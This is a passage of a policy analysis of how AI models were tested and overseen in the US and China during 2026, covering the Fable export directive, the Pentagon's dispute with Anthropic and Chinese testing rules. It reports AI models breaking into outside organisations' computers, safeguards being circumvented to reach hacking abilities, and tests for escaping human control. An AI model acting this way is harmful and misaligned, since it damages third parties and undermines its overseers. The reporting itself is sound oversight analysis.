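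Only cyber abilities count towards the threshold for a covered frontier model. A model that is mediocre at hacking would not qualify, even if it could guide a novice through making a pathogen or deceive the people testing it. Officials had some reason to start with cyber abilities, since Mythos had made the cyber danger concrete, the NSA knows the subject, and it is fairly easy to check whether a break-in worked. CAISI can still run biological tests under its own agreements. The narrow threshold would do most harm if companies or officials came to treat the NSA's review as general proof that a model is safe.

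Trump also ruled out forcing developers to take part, and nothing in this part of the order authorises officials to require a licence or permission for a new model. The Congressional Research Service lists gaps that may result: a big developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to reveal the risks.

Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether any of this has happened. There are good reasons to classify such tests: developers could train models to pass published ones, and criminals could learn from them what to try. Those reasons don't apply to the framework for companies. In September, more than five weeks after the deadline for finishing it, a coalition of advocates was still asking Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until he does, outsiders can't check which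 developers have used the review, or on what terms.

The closest thing to a public case predates the framework. On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a "short-term step" while it and the administration worked out a repeatable process, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which does not name the company. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) identifies the model.

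### Eighteen days without Fable

OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased Washington. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

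According to public reporting summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers knew how to get round the safeguards and reach the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed how serious this was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complains that the letter gave no details and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. It says the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

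Anthropic says that before Fable's launch, the company, the US government, the British institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, and that none found a universal way to defeat them. The government's side is harder to judge. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that officials had not published the directive.

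On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos again. Four days later he lifted the remaining controls, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he said the government had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Researchers use "alignment" to mean something different from serving a country's interests.

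The episode did add some testing. Anthropic built a new filter for cyber misuse, which also blocks more harmless programming requests, and CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers considered both versions "extraordinarily strong". If they already held that view of the old safeguards by 12 June, the government overrode its own testers. Otherwise, it withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people before doing the tests.

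The directive was meant to keep a dangerous model from hostile powers, but for two weeks it also hindered safety work, because it covered some of the people best placed to assess the danger. Foreign employees at Anthropic who tested Fable or Mythos would have needed a licence to continue. So would most staff at the British institute, which had helped test Fable before its launch, because they are foreigners under American law.

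One of Lutnick's two legal grounds was a regulation that lets the department restrict exports when there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported capabilities give that worry a factual basis, but they find no precedent for using the regulation to impose a licence requirement on every foreigner worldwide. In three earlier opinions, the department had told companies that letting foreigners use cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill that would give officials power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

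Lutnick had still stopped the use of a model against its developer's will, which no outside evaluator can do. Developers could conclude that they should test safeguards harder before a launch, since a recall is expensive. They could also conclude that cooperating with government testers offers little protection, and that a tip from another company can undo months of work. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress sets it out in law with a transparent process based on technical facts.

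### Six companies promise to police themselves

That summer's break-ins by AI models moved the discussion beyond hacking by human criminals. By September, Anthropic had reported a fourth break-in by Claude models, and Meta had disclosed its own incident. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as Washington's response to these failures. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Trump signed the accord on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

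Under the accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company undertakes to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release. This includes monitoring for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company must also make sure that its models do not break into systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check that these controls work. Both report to an independent committee of the board, which must make sure the problems are fixed.

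The accord brought alignment back into a federal document about frontier models, after a June order that dealt only with cyber abilities. It also addresses a newly reported weakness. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. Duball adds that, according to company emails, the executives had called for faster testing. A board committee that hears directly from auditors might have learned of those warnings in time.

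The signatories initially set no dates, but they agreed to some at a meeting with officials on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives those dates.

| What each company has promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to keep watch on the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
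| A public plan, with dates, for building technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Basic in-house standards that those controls must meet | January 2027 |
| A board committee meeting on whether the company is complying (a goal, not a firm promise) | January 2027 |

None of these is a deadline for a finished audit, so a company could hire an auditor in December and release several models before the auditor reports. The auditor also has to judge whether a company's controls work, which might not involve testing a model. Companies choose their auditors and will presumably pay them, as with financial audits, whereas METR refuses developers' money.

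A company that breaks its promises under the accord faces no penalty. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) raised the problem of enforcement before the text was released. Trump answered that the accord is "morally binding". The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn their promises into law, but Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

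A new task force will oversee these promises. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and one of its vice chairs is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), the task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". How strictly it treats a late or superficial audit may depend on which faction has more influence at the time.

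### More reach over fewer dangers

| Measure | Dangers it covers | Compulsory? | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order of 2023 (revoked) | Biological weapons, hacking, manipulation of events, self-copying | Yes, but only reporting | The federal government |
| CAISI's agreements | Mainly hacking, biological and chemical weapons | No | CAISI and the developer |
| Trump's order of June 2026 | Hacking | No | Federal agencies, and developers "as appropriate" |
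| Lutnick's letter of June 2026 | Hacking | Yes | The Commerce Department and Anthropic |
| Accord of September 2026 | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, alignment | No | A committee of the company's board |

By the end of 2026, American officials could examine models from more companies than when Trump took office, and one official had shown that he could take a model off the market. The administration would probably not have done either for the sake of "safety", a word it had removed from its own institute's name. Security concerns persuaded people whom safety researchers had failed to persuade, and brought in the NSA, which can test models' hacking skills using secret knowledge that no nonprofit has. On this evidence, national-security framing does not simply crowd out testing.

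The gain is uneven, though. No compulsory measure was still in force as the year began to turn, since Biden's reporting duty had gone and Lutnick had lifted his controls. Hacking appears in every row of the table, but alignment appears only in the accord, under which the companies assess their own work and hire whoever checks it. A flaw that might lead to loss of control is therefore the most likely to be missed, unless the British institute or a private evaluator happens to look for it. American officials also don't have to publish what they find. An agency such as the NSA, which attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones, may have reasons to keep quiet about a weakness it could use.

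The other drawback is the discretion officials have. In June the government forced Fable offline over a technique that, by Anthropic's account, had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. After a summer in which models from several companies broke into other organisations' computers, its main response was an accord without penalties. Officials may have had good reasons for treating the cases so differently, but they did not have to give any. A developer deciding how much to test before its next launch therefore has to guess what Washington will tolerate.

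## What happens to safeguards and testing when the military is the customer?

In 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites these agreements as evidence that the US government wants to buy frontier AI for military use. The sums were modest for the companies. Anthropic's agreement, for example, ran for two years, so it could bring in about $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of its 2026 revenue.

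A defence customer can change how a developer handles safety. It can keep secret what the model does in service, set deadlines for new versions, demand that the developer lift its limits on use, and threaten the developer's other business if it refuses. Anthropic's refusal to lift its last two limits led to lawsuits that put much of this on the public record.

### What Anthropic had already conceded

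*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions, runs safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. The policy rules out applications "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready".

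Claude Gov, the version the Pentagon has used since March 2025, has weaker protection. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. By January 2026 the Pentagon's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

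This secrecy cuts Anthropic off from the monitoring that normally reveals flaws after release. The company learns only what the Pentagon chooses to pass on, so testing the model before use matters more. The Pentagon and its cloud providers do that testing without Anthropic's supervision. They give each new Claude model realistic prompts and compare its answers with baselines and with people's answers. Military testers are better placed than METR in that they don't need the developer's goodwill.

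### A deadline of five o'clock

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform for the Pentagon's three million staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but kept the limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

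In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Dario Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

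The contractual limit on weapons is similar to a test result, because the company is stating what its product is not ready for. The limit on surveillance is partly a judgment about what the law should forbid, and an AI company has no special authority on that.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting duty, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security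 and the second that it is essential to it.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from any commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defence. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). Amodei reportedly dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked.

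Hegseth's ban on contractors threatened Anthropic far more than losing a $200 million agreement did. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the company presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

### Why the Pentagon objected

A military that plans an operation around software needs to know that the software will do what commanders ask. Michael gave the government's reasons in a memo on 2 March, writing that Anthropic wanted terms that would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law" and a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that at a meeting in December, the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. That requirement would be a serious handicap in a crisis.

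Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but officials could reasonably wonder what would happen next time. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude had already refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government's case, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), is that a military supplier can't depend on a company that might "pull the plug at any time".

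The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which backed the government, put the principle most clearly. It argued that a company is free to criticise officials and turn down their business, but can't become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war, and few people would want a missile manufacturer to choose which wars its missiles could be used in. This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being hostile or wrong about surveillance.

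A missile manufacturer tells the army at what temperatures its missile works, and few people would call that a veto. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is defensible as long as it rests on similar evidence about what its models can do reliably. The limit becomes harder to defend if the company keeps it once models are reliable enough for the job.

Michael's claim that Anthropic might sabotage Claude was much weaker. He warned that Claude could contain backdoors and that Anthropic could disable it or change its behaviour during a battle. But Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the model does not change by itself. The government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

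Government lawyers then argued in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. If so, this applies to OpenAI's and Google's models as much as to Anthropic's, and it is a good reason to test every model more carefully before soldiers rely on it.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two places because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

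| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Measures in dispute | Trump's and Hegseth's bans, and a designation under a law that Congress passed after concerns raised in 2010 | A designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Decision | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reasons | Officials punished the company for criticising them, gave it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no sound basis for fearing sabotage | The department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, and acted over a contract term rather than the company's opinions |

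Judge Rita Lin, who decided the Californian case, doubted that officials really feared a saboteur. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." The judges in Washington gave officials more latitude. In the majority's view, the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

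On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Until the court decides otherwise, Claude is barred from the Pentagon's systems, but other parts of the government can use it. This division has been less clear in practice. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein cites reports from June that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers in the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, to work on offensive cyber operations.

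The dispute endangers testing indirectly. Nobody in it asked Anthropic to test Claude less, and Michael's objections concerned control of military operations more than competition with China. But even Lin agreed that the Pentagon is free to buy AI from whomever it likes, and under the appeals court's ruling it can also treat a supplier's insistence on limits as a security risk. A lab that finds in testing that its model is unreliable for some military task now has a reason to keep that finding out of the contract.

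### How the Pentagon's strategy weighs speed

Competition between states is much more prominent in the AI strategy issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. Hegseth used it to require "any lawful use" language in every AI contract within 180 days. He describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future in which "speed wins", though in the public text he mentions only "adversaries", not China by name.

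Hegseth judges that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he expects the department to act accordingly. He does not define alignment. In a passage about adopting AI, "imperfect alignment" most naturally means that models don't quite do what people intend. But elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for policies that agree with one another, so he may have meant that offices should not wait for everyone to agree.

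If he meant the technical sense, he accepts that misaligned models are dangerous but judges delay to be worse. He gives no estimate of either risk. He also applies the same judgment to very different uses, from office paperwork to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Speed may well be worth some errors in a program that drafts memos, but it is much harder to justify in one that helps select targets.

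In another passage, Hegseth tells staff to eliminate "blockers" and lists test and evaluation alongside data sharing, contracting and hiring. He could mean that testing is itself a blocker, or that staff should remove whatever delays it. The second reading is plausible because he certainly wants more data sharing, which is on the same list. However, he also sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, so a test required only by department policy would have little protection.

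Under the strategy, Hegseth also wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he makes meeting this deadline a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Anthropic can't patch a Claude model like ordinary software and has to replace it with a new one, so the Pentagon must evaluate each model afresh. That evaluation has to fit into the 30 days along with security checks and installation. Suppliers could give military testers more time by letting them use models before release.

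Project leaders will report their deployment speed every month. Hegseth also ordered metrics for usage, effect on missions and the "objectivity" of models, but the public text includes none for accidents or reliability. An official with a promising but erratic system would therefore have numbers to justify fielding it early but not delaying it.

Trump moved partway back towards testing in a national security memorandum on 6 June. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reports that the memorandum requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across the national-security agencies, while still directing them to adopt AI faster. It also bans unlawful surveillance of Americans, but this does not resolve Amodei's complaint about surveillance that the law still permits.

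### Half the staff of the testing office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's independent check on new weapons. It oversees tests of whether equipment works in realistic conditions. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function the law does not require, on the grounds that such work slowed the delivery of weapons to troops.

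The Pentagon's testing office had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, according to The Washington Times (2025). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives the new limit as 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, a cut of 51 percent. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* measures the cut from 126 authorised civilian posts rather than from actual staff, and adds that staffing later partly recovered. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. Forty-eight salaries would account for only a small part of that, so most of the savings must come from elsewhere, probably from the outside contractors whose support he also ended.

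Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the results a year later. *Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to the field. That gap may predate the cut, since the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but the cut made it harder to close.

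Outsiders will also find it harder to learn what the remaining testers discover, because the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports in August 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said the staff cut was at least partly a response to the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a missile-defence project. Fear of falling behind in AI probably did not cause it. The cut still matters for AI because Hegseth halved the office that might have warned him about new models before he told the department to field them within 30 days.

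Even fewer staff specialised in AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the responsible use of military AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon then had 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each filled post. The armed services and other agencies also have their own testers, but these three people could hardly have examined many systems themselves.

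### Does talk of a race lower military standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued that it does, nine months before Hegseth issued his strategy. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* begins with the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found modern risk analysis during the nuclear arms race. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and a design target far below that. Starr thought engineers should measure risks and let society decide which to accept.

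Khlaaf and Myers West accuse today's AI companies, and many AI safety organisations, of invoking a race with China and speculative existential risks to set their own, looser safety limits. They say these groups also borrow terms such as "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose, without the rigour that engineers expect. They argue that military systems then enter service with weaknesses that China could exploit, which helps destroy the American lead that the looser limits were meant to protect.

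The Cold War is a less comforting precedent than this suggests. Starr's limits were for power stations, while the US Air Force flew patrols with live hydrogen bombs until crashes in 1966 and 1968 scattered plutonium over parts of Spain and Greenland. Khlaaf and Myers West are more persuasive about the present. Hegseth's strategy appeals to a race and states no limit on acceptable failures, much as they had warned. To show that standards have fallen, they would need an example of a military AI system that passed a weaker test than earlier equipment had to.

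Armed forces arguably have better reasons than most customers to want reliable systems. A model that misidentifies a tank can get soldiers killed, and troops won't use equipment they distrust. GAO similarly argues that responsible development lets armed forces adopt AI "quickly and confidently". The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about reliability, and Trump's June memorandum cited the need to protect American troops as a reason for testing.

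This reply is right about some failures. Trout's review of accident economics found that firms take more care when accidents hurt customers who can judge a product's safety. Soldiers are in that position when a system jams or misses. They are less likely to notice or suffer from a model that collects too much information about Americans or wrongly marks a civilian building as a target. A military customer could therefore demand excellent tests of battlefield performance and still neglect tests for these other failures. The officials who decide when to field a system may also face different pressures from the soldiers who use it, particularly if their superiors measure speed every month.

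### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the day after Trump's ban on Anthropic, the United States and Israel began a war against Iran in which an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The military used Maven, a system that finds objects in images and video and directs analysts to them. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

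Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Fox News reports that the military confirmed using advanced AI tools in the war and said that people make the final decisions. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, which is unsurprising because Anthropic cannot see its customer's prompts.

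This evidence does not establish whether a flaw in an AI model contributed to the deaths. If the main cause was outdated intelligence, testing Claude on its own would not have revealed the problem, but a realistic test of the whole system, with old data and analysts working under time pressure, might have.

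## Is China running the same race, and how do its developers test?

Hegseth wants the Pentagon to hurry because he expects America's adversaries to hurry too. That expectation is partly about China's aims, on which China experts disagree. Chinese laboratories' ambitions don't always match the government's, and both affect what the laboratories test for.

### Spreading AI or building superintelligence

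Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI to make factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices more productive, and are not trying to achieve AGI. He points to the government's 2017 plan and its newer "AI Plus" initiative, both of which concern using AI in particular industries. Robotics is a priority in the latest Five-Year Plan and for a new $138 billion state venture fund.

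Channing Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Chinese officials want adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A government racing to AGI would more naturally set targets for what its best models can do. The "Manhattan Project-like program" that Chan describes in China is meant to make chips.

Party theorists often write about AI in the same practical way. In a June 2026 article in *Hongqi Wengao*, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (What We Need More as AI Grows Stronger), Yang Jianlei called AI a new "production tool" and wrote that people do not really want a second kind of mind, independent of their own.

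The other reading rests mainly on what developers say. Chan himself notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported in November that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) recalls that several AI experts long insisted that neither China's government nor its laboratories believed in AGI. Statements like Zhipu's make that claim hard to defend for the laboratories, although companies also say such things to attract investors and staff.

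Both readings can be right, because one is about ministries and the other about companies. It is harder to tell whether officials prefer their modest aims or lack the means for bigger ones. Chan thinks both play a part. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If the main constraint is a shortage of computing power, China could turn towards AGI once it makes enough chips.

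Developers' aims matter more for safety testing than the aims of government ministries. A company that wants its models to train their own successors needs to test for loss of control, even if the government only wants to use AI to improve factories.

Some Chinese developers feel that they are in a race. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips. Liu expects AI to do his job as well as he can within six months or a year. He keeps working because he thinks other companies would build the same models without him, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He particularly doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His post doesn't show what DeepSeek's managers think, but American developers make the same argument about China to justify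 continuing their own work.

### Three months behind, or seven

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the American lead in days. He took the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

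Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lead in hacking was twice as long. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimates that the cyber gap was four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It thinks the gap has broadly held since then.

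The gap can also be measured in test scores and computing power rather than time. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that at its launch in October, Kimi scored 55 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points below the leader. Six weeks later the gap was 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The US lead in computing power is far larger. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

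| What the measure compares | Date in 2026 | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 4 November | 64 days |
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 3 December | 93 days |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 (Barry) | October | 6–7 months |
| Hacking, best open-weight models (UK AI Security Institute) | July | 4–7 months |
| Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison) | 23 October | 3 points |
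| Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro (EconoTimes) | 4 December | 11–12 points |
| Share of AI computing capacity since 2022 (Bogaart and colleagues) | November | 72% to 10% |

Timing explains much of the spread. Raschka's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. The other 29 days accumulated after the release, and the gap will keep growing by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. In the same weeks, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models, which would explain why the deficit grew from three points to 11 or 12, though Artificial Analysis also sometimes changes the tests in that index. Barry wrote before Kimi's weights were out, so his figure describes an older Chinese model.

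In China the gap looked even wider that summer. She Zongming (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (After Two Quiet Months, Has Kimi K3.1 Pro Saved Face for Chinese Models?) that from late July until Kimi's launch, Chinese companies released only fast, cheap versions of their models and no flagships. People began to ask whether Chinese developers were finished. Measuring the gap in early October would have supported their doubts, but measuring it on 4 November would not have.

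The choice of skill also matters. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging every model by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular period. Once the leaders score nearly full marks on an old test, a follower can match them on it while remaining well behind on newer and harder tasks.

All the comparisons cover only models the public can use. Raschka notes that American laboratories may reach a given score months before they release anything. Some Chinese companies also keep their best models closed, so the best open-weight model may not be China's best. The range of three to seven months therefore describes released models fairly well but is a poor guide to what either side has in its laboratories.

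### Compulsory tests for forbidden content

China has required a safety assessment before launch, which American federal law does not require. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to assess its security and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online content. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), published that summer, described Beijing as leading the way in regulating algorithms and chatbots.

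Under requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, a developer must keep at least 2,000 questions for checking its model's output. It must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of those that testers sample. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of a separate set of harmless questions, so that developers can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

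Most of these questions test whether a model will produce subversive, discriminatory, pornographic or false content. A model could get full marks and still be able to break into a power company's network. Lee thinks Chinese developers' most immediate worry is usually a violation involving politically sensitive content, which can end their business, and that they find it hard to prioritise distant catastrophes when their survival is already at stake. Compulsory testing may therefore leave a small safety team less time to test for dangerous abilities.

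Officials have paid those dangers more attention on paper. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that their AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a policy document without the force of law published in September 2026, covers loss of control. Lee adds that it recognises biological risks from AI. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has its own framework for frontier risks, with "yellow lines" and "red lines". Officials have also announced plans for legislation on the whole life cycle of AI, which could turn some of this into legal duties.

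China's counterpart to the British and American institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities and research bodies that began work in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) wrote that it faced substantial domestic challenges as well as geopolitical tensions. It can bring researchers together and represent them abroad, but developers are not accountable to it as they are to the Cyberspace Administration. Lee thinks the people who work on frontier risks have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

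### What the laboratories disclose

In a discussion of Chinese companies, Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026, of which 3.6 percent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. The total probably includes many minor variants that didn't need their own report, and a company can test without publishing. According to Lee, DeepSeek reportedly evaluates its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. Unpublished tests may still protect the public, but outsiders cannot check how good they were.

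Thorbecke thinks that practice improved in the autumn, and describes steps by five companies.

| Developer | What it did | Kind of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Published an 81-page system card for Hy4, with outside evaluations of frontier risks | Testing, with published results |
| DeepSeek | Had a third party assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control | Testing |
| Zhipu | Reviewed GLM 5.3's security, then released its weights in stages | Review and slower release |
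| Moonshot | Reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Limiting what the model can do |
| Alibaba | Added guardrails to its flagship and kept a more powerful version closed | Safeguards and restricted access |

Only Tencent and DeepSeek clearly had anyone test for dangerous abilities. Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba took precautions that may work well, but their effect is hard to judge without tests before and after. Tencent was the first major Chinese company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks in its card, so there is no earlier card from its peers to compare it with.

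Formal safety pledges have had little visible effect on what developers disclose. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the 2024 Seoul safety commitments, and other Chinese firms later joined a domestic pledge. Yet Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had "10+" people working on product safety, a small team for a company that wants its models to train themselves.

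### A hacking model for anyone to download

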